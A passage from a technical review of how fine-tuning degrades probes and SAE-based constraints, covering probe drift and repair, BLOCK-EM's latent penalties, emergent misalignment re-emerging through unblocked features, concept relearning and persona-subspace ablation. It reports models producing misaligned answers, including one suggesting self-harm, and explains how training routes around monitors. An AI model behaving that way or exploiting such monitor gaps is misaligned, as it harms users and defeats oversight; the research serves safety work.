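|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
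| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

An outdated cutoff can't explain these losses, because AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff. Duan refitted the probes in 42 of the comparisons and typically recovered 98% of the lost AUC, so in most cases the information was still available in the same layer, but along a different direction.

Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix $A$ so that $A h_{\text{new}}$ is close to $h_{\text{old}}$, and applies the frozen probe to $A h_{\text{new}}$. This fixed all 111 stale probes in the repair test, where a fix meant recovering at least half of the lost AUC or getting back above 0.70. Recovery was often much better than that. For personal information, the repaired probes reached an AUC of about 0.86, the same as on the original model.

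The repair matrix learns to make the new model's activations resemble the old model's for the same text. That works well for a property of the text, such as whether it contains a phone number. But for a property of the model, such as whether it intends to comply, the old activations may no longer be the right target. The repair could then hide a real change in the model, and AUC does not measure this problem.

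Probes for some properties were far more fragile than others. After all updates, including quantisation, 57% of the probes for personal information had lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of the refusal probes. One of the LoRA updates trained the models to rewrite text without personal information, which probably changed the activations those probes depend on. But another update trained refusal behaviour and left the refusal probes largely intact, so retraining a behaviour does not always break the probe for it.

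Tsatsos obtained a more encouraging result with larger changes to the model. Tsatsos fitted a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 outputs from a stronger one. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUC on XSTest, around 0.9 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

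A moderate rotation does less damage than one might expect. If the two classes form equally spread, round clouds whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, the best probe has an AUC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line between the centres turns by an angle $\theta$, the frozen probe keeps only the part of the separation that lies along its own direction:

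$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

A probe that starts at 0.90 would fall to 0.87 after a turn of 30 degrees, to 0.74 after 60, and to 0.50 after 90. Tsatsos's probes did better than this, keeping 88% to 98% of the available separation on the DeepSeek models, where the formula predicts 82% to 86%. Part of the turn was probably perpendicular to the probe's direction and so had no effect on the score. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

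The two studies agree on XSTest, which Duan also used for refusal probes, with a median loss of only 0.005. Duan tested more properties and layers, whereas Tsatsos tested one property and chose the best layer for it, which explains at least some of the difference in their results.

A probe may also keep working partly because it detects the prompt's words, which are the same for every model. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, so they were not simply detecting alarming words. On OR-Bench, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20. The probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous, and 38% to 68% on the DeepSeek models. So the rankings transferred well, but the default cutoff gave more false alarms than before.

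### Lost information

Results are harder to interpret when refitting recovers only part of the loss. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The prompts assign a task to each of several items, add distracting text, and then ask for one item's task. The probe has to identify that task, out of 25, from the model's activations.

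| Probe | Accuracy before training | Accuracy at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Refitted at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

Refitting the probe recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy, so that part of the loss must come from a mismatch between the old probe and the new activations. Since the measure is accuracy, the mismatch could be in the direction, the cutoffs between the 25 tasks, or both.

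The remaining 0.072 may be lost information, but Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that their comparison does not separate rotation from loss. A refitted linear probe can miss information that is not linearly decodable or that takes more examples to find. The size of this remainder is also uncertain, because another refitted probe in the same training run showed no clear trend. The model's own accuracy at the task did fall, from 0.59 to 0.51 on prompts with ten assignments. These results come from a single training run, and reinforcement learning does not always change a model this much. In the checkpoints that Tsatsos tried first, the activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, which was too little change to be worth testing.

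A layer may still contain information that no linear probe can recover. Suppose the yes-cases are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and the no-cases are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. No straight line separates them, but the product of the two coordinates does, since it is $1$ for every yes-case and $-1$ for every no-case. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends first reusing the old probe, then refitting a linear one, fitting a nonlinear one to the same layer, looking in another layer, and finally using a separate model to judge the input or output.

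They found such a case in an image model trained to ignore the background of bird photographs. When they applied three methods for removing a concept at a middle layer, the original probe's accuracy fell to chance, but a nonlinear probe could still identify the background. Because this training acted on the concept directly, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning hides information in this way. But it shows that a concept can remain in the model after the old probe fails.

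A frozen probe sometimes gets worse because fine-tuning has changed what the probe measures. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned chat models on invented documents to give them particular behaviours and beliefs. As a side effect, the models began to treat other made-up companies and people as real. When asked directly whether things were real, the original Qwen3-14B gave real things a probability 87 points higher than made-up ones. After fine-tuning, the gap was 31 points. A probe fitted on the original model to separate truth from falsehood also became less able to tell real things from fictional ones, and its AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

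The probe's score may have fallen because its direction no longer matches how the model represents truth, or because the model itself no longer separates fact from fiction so well. A probe refitted on unrelated true and false statements would recover if the direction had moved, but would still score low on these entities if the model's beliefs had changed. The results of a gentler method also fit both explanations. Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the chat model, which kept the gap at 70 points and the probe's AUC at 0.75.

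Ordinary fine-tuning of a larger chat model, Llama-3.3-70B, cut the gap in its answers from 78 points to 23, almost as large a fall as on Qwen, but the frozen probe's AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

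## Fine-tuning that recovers a blocked behaviour through other features

Developers can use a frozen sparse autoencoder (SAE) to constrain training by adding a loss term that penalises stronger activation of certain latents. This keeps those activations low, but other features may be able to produce the behaviour the penalty was meant to block.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested such a constraint on emergent misalignment, a side effect in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that was trained on vulnerable code and suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

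### Choosing and blocking 20 latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They then gave it 29 prompts on other topics, such as deception, power-seeking and illegal acts. Two other language models graded the severity of each answer, and a grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers, but after one pass through the training data, 40% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned.

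To find the latents responsible, they used a public SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on the output of layer 20. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 separate prompts and kept the 250 latents whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose average activation fell most.

A latent can change without influencing behaviour, so they tested each one by steering, that is, adding a multiple of its decoder direction to the layer's output. They steered the original model in the direction of the change to see if misalignment appeared, and the misaligned model in the opposite direction to see if its misalignment went away. For the best 80 or so latents, they found the strongest steering that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the 20 that removed the most misalignment at that strength and could also produce some in the original model.

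They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \text{average of } \Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is a latent's activation in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. $K^+$ is the set of latents whose activations had risen with misalignment, and $K^-$ is the set whose activations had fallen. The average is over the answer tokens in the training data, and the total loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$.

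The penalty is one-sided, so a latent in $K^+$ is penalised only when fine-tuning raises its activation above its value in the frozen copy. If that value is 0.5, an activation of 0.7 in the fine-tuned model adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the penalty, while an activation of 0.3 adds nothing.

After one epoch with $\lambda = 10^3$, misalignment was 21% instead of 40%, with hardly any incoherent answers. With $\lambda = 10^5$ it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing layers 21 to 32 gave a better trade-off, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed near its normal level.

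The latents found with financial data also worked for other training data, such as bad legal or career advice. A penalty of $\lambda = 13\times10^3$ reduced misalignment by 93% on average over six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models showed the trained behaviour only 4% less often, in relative terms. This test is demanding because the penalty has to prevent broader misalignment without removing the trained behaviour, which is itself bad advice.

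Penalising latents reduced misalignment most when they were chosen by their effects. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce it, and penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. Misalignment dropped sharply once the blocked set reached about 13 latents, but the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect when blocked alone, so the behaviour seems to depend on many latents together.

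Blocking that works across advice domains may not work on very different data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the directions associated with misalignment vary with the training data. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, but removing a direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it, even though both models started from the same model.

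### Misalignment returns with longer training

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. The model they studied most closely, trained for two epochs with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, compared with 21% after one epoch with a weaker penalty of $\lambda = 1{,}000$. The comparison is rough because the longer runs used a constant learning rate, while the shorter ones used a rate that fell to zero.

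Measured rates of emergent misalignment can also depend on incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely an effect of response length. When response lengths were equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

The blocking penalty stayed near zero throughout the longer runs, so the activations of the 20 latents cannot have risen much on the training text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu treated a change of 0.042 in a latent's average activation as large enough to deserve extra attention. At $\lambda = 3{,}000$, a rise of that size on every token would add $3{,}000 \times 0.042^2 \approx 5.3$ to the loss, which is several times a language model's usual loss per token.

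The penalty covers only the financial answers in the training data, so the same latents could have become active again on the 29 test prompts without raising the penalty. Measuring the latents' activations on those prompts would show whether the behaviour had returned through other features.

### Three explanations and their tests

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, more than one of which could be true:

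- **Changed meanings:** the latents no longer stand for the same features, so penalising them misses its target.
- **An incomplete set:** other directions at layer 20 can produce the same behaviour.
- **A bypass in later layers:** layers 21 to 32, which the penalty does not constrain, have learned to produce misaligned answers despite the block.

The table shows which explanations would lead us to expect each result.

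| Test | Result | Changed meanings | Incomplete set | Bypass in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the SAE's reconstruction | still good | possible | expected | expected |
| Freeze layers 21 to 32 | misalignment still returns | expected | expected | not expected |
| Restore the original output of layer 20 | misalignment disappears | expected | expected | not expected |
| Search for latents again | 20 new ones, with weaker effects | partly expected | expected | not expected |
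| Block a set of 100 latents | less misalignment | possible | expected | not expected |

Misalignment returned even with layers 21 to 32 frozen, which is good evidence that it can return without a bypass in later layers. The cause had to be in the output of layer 20. Later layers might still contribute when they are free to change.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu restored layer 20's original output with activation patching, which copies activations from one model's run into another's. As the model with re-emerged misalignment wrote each token, they replaced its layer-20 output for that token with the original model's. Misalignment fell from about 32% to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, so the retrained later layers did not produce misaligned answers when they received normal activations.

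They also patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, and found that patching early layers reduced misalignment more than patching late ones. They treat this as weak evidence that the cause lies in the early layers. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, because a patch after layer 5 changes the prompt representations available to 27 later layers, while a patch after layer 30 affects only two.

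None of this evidence shows whether some latents changed meaning during fine-tuning or the set of blocked latents was incomplete from the start. Patching replaces the whole output of layer 20, so it replaces any latents whose meaning changed along with any that were never blocked.

The only test for changed meanings was whether the SAE still reconstructed the re-emerged model's activations accurately, and it did. But reconstruction can stay accurate after labels become wrong, as with the swapped stripes and spots. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also cite the 2024 results on SAE transfer, but those rely on reconstruction too.

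The new search provides better evidence. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their selection procedure on the re-emerged model and found 20 promising latents. They scored each one by adding the misalignment it could produce in the original model to the misalignment it could remove from the re-emerged one. The average score was 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the first set. If the new latents can produce misalignment in the original model, they could do so before any fine-tuning, which is easier to explain by an incomplete first set than by a change in the latents' meanings. But the paper gives only the combined score, so it is unclear how much misalignment they produced in the original model. The score of 24 comes from the first search, so it doesn't show whether the old latents still have the same effect in the re-emerged model.

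Finally, Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked 100 latents drawn from both searches. Misalignment was lower at every penalty strength and epoch they tried. Their one-epoch experiments suggest that the size of the set explains this, since larger sets generally worked better and the source of the latents made little difference. Blocking an equally large set from the first search alone would show whether the newly found latents mattered.

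Their conclusion that the set was incomplete is still the most plausible one. Each token's activation vector at layer 20 has 4,096 dimensions, and 20 latents can constrain at most 20 directions in that space. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that this kind of fine-tuning changes the average activation of 7–27% of SAE latents, which would be roughly 9,000 to 35,000 latents in an SAE with 131,000. However, a small fraction accounts for most of the change.

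The least tested explanation is still that the original 20 latents changed meaning. A direct test would compare their steering effects, and the texts that activate them, before and after retraining.

### Why no intent is needed

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the total loss fastest. If a penalty discourages changes in one direction, gradient descent changes the weights in other directions that still lower the loss. A model can therefore recover a blocked behaviour without representing the penalty or aiming to avoid it.

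A small example shows why a block can work at first and fail later. Suppose two features, $a$ and $b$, start at zero and both make a model's answers more like the bad advice in its training data, but $a$ has five times the effect of $b$. With a penalty on $a$, the total loss is

$$(1 - a - 0.2b)^2 + \lambda a^2$$

Let $m = a + 0.2b$ be the strength of the bad behaviour. Without the penalty, $m$ grows quickly, and 96% of it comes from $a$. With a large penalty, $a$ stays near zero, but the loss can still reach its minimum of zero at $b = 5$. If $t$ is training time, measured as the number of steps multiplied by a small learning rate, then

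$$m = 1 - e^{-2.08t} \ \text{ without the penalty}, \qquad m \approx 1 - e^{-0.08t} \ \text{ with } a \text{ blocked}$$

| Training time $t$ | Behaviour without the penalty | Behaviour with $a$ blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The block only made the behaviour develop 26 times more slowly, but a developer who stopped at $t = 2$ would think it had worked. The developer would not notice the problem from the penalty term either, because with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ it never exceeds about 0.001.

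BLOCK-EM fits this pattern. Stronger blocking left the fine-tuning loss slightly higher after one epoch, so fine-tuning could still lower it through unblocked features. Kaczér and colleagues similarly describe emergent misalignment as happening when moving towards a bad persona is the best way to lower the fine-tuning loss. They cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one narrow domain.

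A broader penalty leaves the model fewer ways to recover a blocked behaviour, but it can also block useful learning. Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty, which discourages any change in the model's output probabilities on the training data. It greatly reduced emergent misalignment but hindered learning on an arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. The protection may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues saw misalignment spread after only a little training without the penalty.

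Another approach is to change the data so that the bad persona no longer lowers the loss. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary examples that an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do. In the example above, this would mean adding data on which both $a$ and $b$ raise the loss. This method gave the best overall results of those they tested, after they filtered out refusals, which had made the model less coherent.

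### Pruned concepts that reappear

Before BLOCK-EM, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) showed in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* that language models can rebuild a deleted concept. They used three small models, DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2, trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all of a model's neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

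The table gives F1 scores for labelling all kinds of names, averaged over three runs.

| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | Two epochs of retraining | Eight epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place names | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place names | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability and recovered nearly all of it within two epochs. The results for DistilGPT2 are harder to interpret, because removing the place-name neurons did less damage than removing the same number of neurons at random. The place-name neurons may not have been essential to the task.

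After retraining, the concept of place names reappeared in earlier layers. In DistilBERT, the neurons most responsive to place names were most common in layer 6, the last layer, before pruning. After retraining, they were most common in layer 4. In DistilGPT2, the peak moved from layer 6 to layer 5. In GPT-2, these neurons were more common in later layers before pruning and were spread fairly evenly after retraining. Lo and colleagues measured responsiveness by ranking neurons within each model, so some neurons always score highly. The results therefore show where the concept was relatively strong, but not how strong it was overall.

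Neurons that took over the concept had often already responded to something related. One neuron in DistilBERT's layer 5 initially responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". By the eighth epoch, "Bronze" had returned to its top words, so the neuron represented a mixture of old and new concepts. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is only a tendency.

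Some recovery was to be expected, because the task still required the models to recognise place names. Retraining also did not penalise the concept, which makes this an easier case for relearning than BLOCK-EM. The more informative results are how quickly the models recovered and that the concept moved to other layers, where a check of the original neurons would miss it.

### Removing a direction throughout fine-tuning

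Instead of pruning once or adding a penalty, developers can remove a direction from the activations at every step of fine-tuning. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unwanted directions, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h$$

Later layers then receive nothing along those directions, and no gradient passes back through them.

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used a method they called concept ablation fine-tuning. They chose directions they could interpret, removed them during fine-tuning, and evaluated the model with the removal switched off. According to the summary in Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code fell about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a Mistral model. The reduction therefore lasted after the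 removal stopped, but this doesn't show whether it would survive further training.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested longer training. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. At each of three layers, the main differences in activations gave a subspace of up to four dimensions, out of 5,120. Nadaf then removed these subspaces while fine-tuning the model on bad advice, and evaluated it with the removal switched off.

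| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, one epoch | 27.7% |
| Random subspace removed, one epoch | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace removed, one epoch | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, two epochs | 25.3% |
| Persona subspace removed, two epochs | 0.024% |

Unlike in BLOCK-EM, misalignment did not return in the second epoch, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on. That behaviour fell from 90% of answers to zero. Nadaf judged both behaviours with the same alignment scores, so any model that looks aligned everywhere will also seem to have stopped giving the bad advice. Nadaf could not tell whether the method had removed misalignment or the model's ability to play any bad character.

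Alternatively, the model may have learned to give bad advice, but only when the persona subspace is missing. Switching the removal off would then restore the subspace and hide this behaviour. One could test this by evaluating the finished model with the removal still on.

The constraint's effect also depends on where it is applied. When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in a matching run without the constraint. The weights could still change in other directions, and those changes produced the same behaviour.

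Subtracting a misalignment direction during fine-tuning can leave a model more misaligned once the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while constantly subtracting such a direction from its activations. When they turned the subtraction off, 50% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 24% after ordinary fine-tuning. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave 16% to 19%. Drake and Eberstadt attribute the increase to the optimiser compensating for the subtraction.

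This could happen if, for example, the training loss is lowest when the activation along the bad direction is 3. The weights then have to supply whatever part of that 3 the intervention does not.

| During training | The weights learn to supply | Activation after the intervention ends |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Add 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the direction completely | no pressure to change | about the original value |

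Adding the bad direction during training can therefore protect a model. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call this preventive steering. Kaczér and colleagues found that it prevented emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning its task. The arithmetic covers only one direction, so it doesn't rule out other routes to the same behaviour. Nadaf reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues also tried penalising a trait's direction directly, and that the trait returned along other directions.

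Removing the persona subspace after fine-tuning was much less effective. When Nadaf removed it from the activations of an already misaligned model, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%. The remaining misalignment may come through other directions, or removal at this stage may be a weaker intervention.

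## Methods that keep features stable while the network adapts

BLOCK-EM's penalty limited 20 latents and left the rest of the layer free to change. Other methods try to protect most of what a network has learned while it learns something new. They do this by holding fixed things such as the inputs to frozen neurons, the activations, or the set of latents that are active on each image. A method that holds more fixed is likely to pass more of the four tests (accuracy, stability, intervention and dependence), but it leaves the network less able to learn. Most of the evidence concerns performance on old tasks, which is not one of the four tests.

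### Cutting the paths into frozen neurons

A frozen neuron's input comes from the frozen neurons $F$ and the trainable neurons $T$ in the layer before it:

$$a_i = \sum_{j\in F} w_{ij}h_j + \sum_{j\in T} w_{ij}h_j$$

Freezing fixes every $w_{ij}$, but training still changes the activations $h_j$ in the right-hand sum. DEFT, a method that Mobahi and Bartlett proposed in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026), sets the weights in that sum to zero. Frozen neurons in the first layer then depend only on the image, and those in each later layer depend only on frozen neurons in the layer before. The frozen neurons together therefore compute a fixed function of the image, provided that the network's normalisation settings don't change either. DEFT keeps the connections from frozen to trainable neurons, so trainable neurons can still use the frozen features.

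This guarantee applies only after the weights are set to zero. That step changes the frozen neurons' activations once, before any training, so a developer would have to recheck the labels after it.

The image classifier in which Aguilar tested this cut was VGG-8, a small convolutional network that learned photographs first and house-number digits afterwards. Aguilar's own rule for choosing which neurons to freeze starts from a neuron's capacity $c_i$, which is the length of its vector of outgoing weights multiplied by its typical activation (the root mean square). In a layer of $N$ neurons with total capacity $E$, a neuron's removal-value is

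$$\Phi_i = \frac{N c_i}{E - c_i}$$

In a layer of three neurons with capacities of 6, 3 and 1, the scores are 4.5, 1.3 and 0.3. Capacities of 60, 30 and 10 give the same scores, so a developer can compare neurons across layers with very different activation sizes. Within a layer, neurons rank in the same order by score as by capacity.

The table shows accuracy on the old photographs after training on digits. There were 20 old classes, so guessing gives 5%.

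| Connections from trainable to frozen neurons | Frozen neurons chosen by | 40% frozen | 70% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | removal-value | 18.5% | 57.3% |
| Cut | DEFT's rule | 13.9% | 52.1% |
| Cut | chance | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| Left in place | removal-value | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Left in place | chance | 7.4% | 7.0% |

All of these networks reached about 81% on the digits. With the connections left in place, freezing 70% of the neurons preserved almost nothing, no matter how Aguilar chose them. After the connections were cut, randomly chosen neurons were as stable as well-chosen ones, but their old-task accuracy was close to guessing, probably because the cut itself had damaged their features by removing inputs they needed.

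The method also needs a large frozen core. With 40% frozen, even the best choice preserved less than the 32.6% kept by training the whole network at one twentieth of the learning rate. In related runs, retraining only the final layer kept 62.8% on the photographs but reached only 34.8% on the digits.

Removal-value measures how much a neuron contributes to the next layer, whether or not anyone can interpret the neuron. Aguilar did not try to protect a concept layer this way, which would require putting the whole layer in the core, along with enough of the neurons that feed it.

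### Shared paths in a transformer

In VGG-8, each connection runs from one neuron to another, so a developer can cut exactly those that start at trainable neurons. In a transformer, every attention block and feed-forward block adds its output to the shared running representation, called the residual stream. A feed-forward neuron in layer $\ell$ reads the sum

$$h = e + \sum_{k<\ell}(A_k + M_k) + A_\ell$$

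where $e$ is the token's initial embedding, and $A_k$ and $M_k$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $k$. The contributions are already added together when the neuron reads them, so none of its weights carries only the trainable part. Setting a weight to zero would also remove what the frozen neurons contributed to that coordinate.

Aguilar measured where the changes in frozen neurons' inputs came from. Attention accounted for about 49% of the change and trainable feed-forward neurons for 27%. The other 24% came from frozen neurons, because those in early layers received changed inputs and passed changed outputs to later ones.

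Since the paths can't be closed, Aguilar's method for transformers tries to limit what travels along them. It freezes attention completely, then freezes the feed-forward weights whose updates would disturb the output most. Suppose training changes the weight $W_{ij}$, which multiplies the input $x_j$ and feeds the output $y_i$, by an amount $\delta$. The output then changes by $\delta x_j$, regardless of the weight's previous value. If all updates are about the same size and their signs are independent, the expected squared disturbances add up, and each weight's share is proportional to its drift-value

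$$\pi_{ij} = r_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]$$

where $r_i^2$ measures how strongly a change in $y_i$ affects what the block writes to the stream. With $r_i^2 = 0.5$, a weight whose input has an average square of 4 scores 2, and one whose input has an average square of 1 scores 0.5. Computing the scores takes one run over 12 short prompts, with no labels or gradients. Aguilar calls the whole policy Guarded Freezing: choose by removal-value where the incoming paths can be cut, and by drift-value where they can't.

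Aguilar tested drift-value by teaching 150 invented facts to the language model Qwen3-1.7B and teaching the image model DINOv3 to recognise 3D shapes from sets of points. The language column below shows the lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 25%. The image column shows accuracy on ordinary photographs after training at a deliberately high learning rate.

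| Frozen during training | Language model, old tasks | Image model, old task |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 57.7% | 72.8% |
| Nothing | 26.3% | 2.5% |
| Attention | 35.6% | 9.7% |
| Attention and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 42.6% | 18.7% |
| Attention and the top 35% by drift-value | 50.2% | 44.0% |

The models learned the new task about equally well in every case, getting 99% of the facts and 87–89% of the shapes right. The empirical Fisher, an older score based on squared gradients, kept 51.1% on the language tasks, too close to drift-value's 50.2% to tell which is better. For the image model, freezing the entire original network and adding new feed-forward neurons worked far better. This kept accuracy on photographs at 72.5%, almost the original level, and reached 86.8% on shapes.

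Aguilar judged all these policies by old-task accuracy and did not test whether individual neurons or probes kept their meaning. Old-task accuracy is weak evidence about labels, since a network can solve the old task with swapped coordinates, as in the stripes and spots example. But such large drops in accuracy make it unlikely that the old readings stayed the same. Running a few frozen probes before and after training would have taken little extra work.

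### Penalising changes in activations

A penalty on activations leaves every weight free to change, as long as the activations stay close to their old values. This gives a direct limit on how far a frozen readout can drift. If a linear probe has weights $w$ and training moves the activations from $h_0$ to $h$, then

$$|w\cdot h - w\cdot h_0| \le \|w\|\,\|h-h_0\|$$

For a probe with $\|w\| = 1$, a shift of length 0.1 in the activations can change the score by at most 0.1. A penalty on the weights doesn't give such a simple limit, because later computation can amplify a small change in weights.

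Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, compared the two kinds of penalty. They fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP on ten classification tasks, one at a time, and measured how well it still handled the others. Their term for a loss of this ability is concept forgetting. Their activation penalty, LDIFS, is

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average over training images of } \|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0(x)\|^2$$

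where $\Phi$ joins together activations from several layers, and $\Phi_0$ comes from the original model. They report that preserving only the last layer's activations was not effective.

The table averages their results over the ten tasks. In each case, the classifier on top of the encoder started from a linear probe fitted to the new task.

| Penalty | Accuracy on the new task | Average change on other tasks | Change on other tasks after learning street-view digits |
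|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | −2.6 points | −8.7 points |
| On weights | 90.7% | +0.3 points | −2.1 points |
| On activations (LDIFS) | 91.7% | +0.9 points | −0.3 points |

The activation penalty preserved more than the weight penalty without reducing accuracy on the new task. When the researchers trained on satellite photographs and computed the penalty only on those images, activations for everyday objects and traffic signs also stayed close to their old values.

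However, Mukhoti and colleagues measured forgetting with refitted probes. CLIP has its own readout, which uses its text encoder to turn class names into vectors and picks the name closest to the image. They didn't use it because fine-tuning only the image encoder can misalign the two encoders even when a new linear probe still separates the classes. Refitting is sensible for someone who wants to reuse the encoder and will fit a new classifier anyway, but it hides the misalignment that someone who wants to keep old labels needs to detect. LDIFS probably does well on frozen readouts because the activations moved so little, but these results don't test that.

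Concept rehearsal and ICICLE's penalty apply the same idea to the readings themselves, which leaves the activations free to change wherever the readings don't.

### Penalising new features in CLIP

An activation penalty treats all directions alike. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) proposed SAE-FT in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*. This method restricts which features may be active but lets their strengths change. They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the original encoder's final activations, keeping the 16 strongest latents for each image. They then froze the SAE and fine-tuned the encoder with two penalties.

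Let $r_0$ and $r$ be the activations before and after fine-tuning, and $s_0$ and $s$ the corresponding latents. One penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{resid}} = \|(r-r_0) - W_{\text{dec}}(s-s_0)\|^2$$

Morelli and colleagues describe this penalty as keeping changes within the span of the SAE's directions. But the SAE has 2,048 directions in a 512-dimensional space, so their span is probably the whole space and that constraint would rule out very little. The penalty can be rearranged as $\|(r-\hat r)-(r_0-\hat r_0)\|^2$, where $\hat r$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $r$, so it penalises any change in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. This stops the encoder from putting new information there.

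The other penalty applies only to latents that were inactive on the same image in the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = \frac{1}{2048}\sum_{k\,:\,s_{0,k}=0}|s_k|$$

Suppose a photograph of a fire engine originally activates "red paint" at 3, "wheels" at 2 and "ladder" at 1. Fine-tuning can raise "ladder" to 3 and lower "red paint" to 0.5 without increasing the penalty. If it activates "flames", which was inactive before, the penalty rises. The formula does not directly penalise removing a feature, but the SAE always keeps 16 latents, so one can drop out only if another replaces it, and the replacement is penalised.

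Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested it on four altered versions of the dataset, such as sketches. They compared SAE-FT with a plain penalty on $\|r-r_0\|^2$, called L2 below, which resembles LDIFS but uses only the final activations. WiSE-FT, an older method, averages the original and fine-tuned weights. The values in the last two columns come from applying the original SAE to each model. Feature overlap is the share of active latents that the model has in common with the original.

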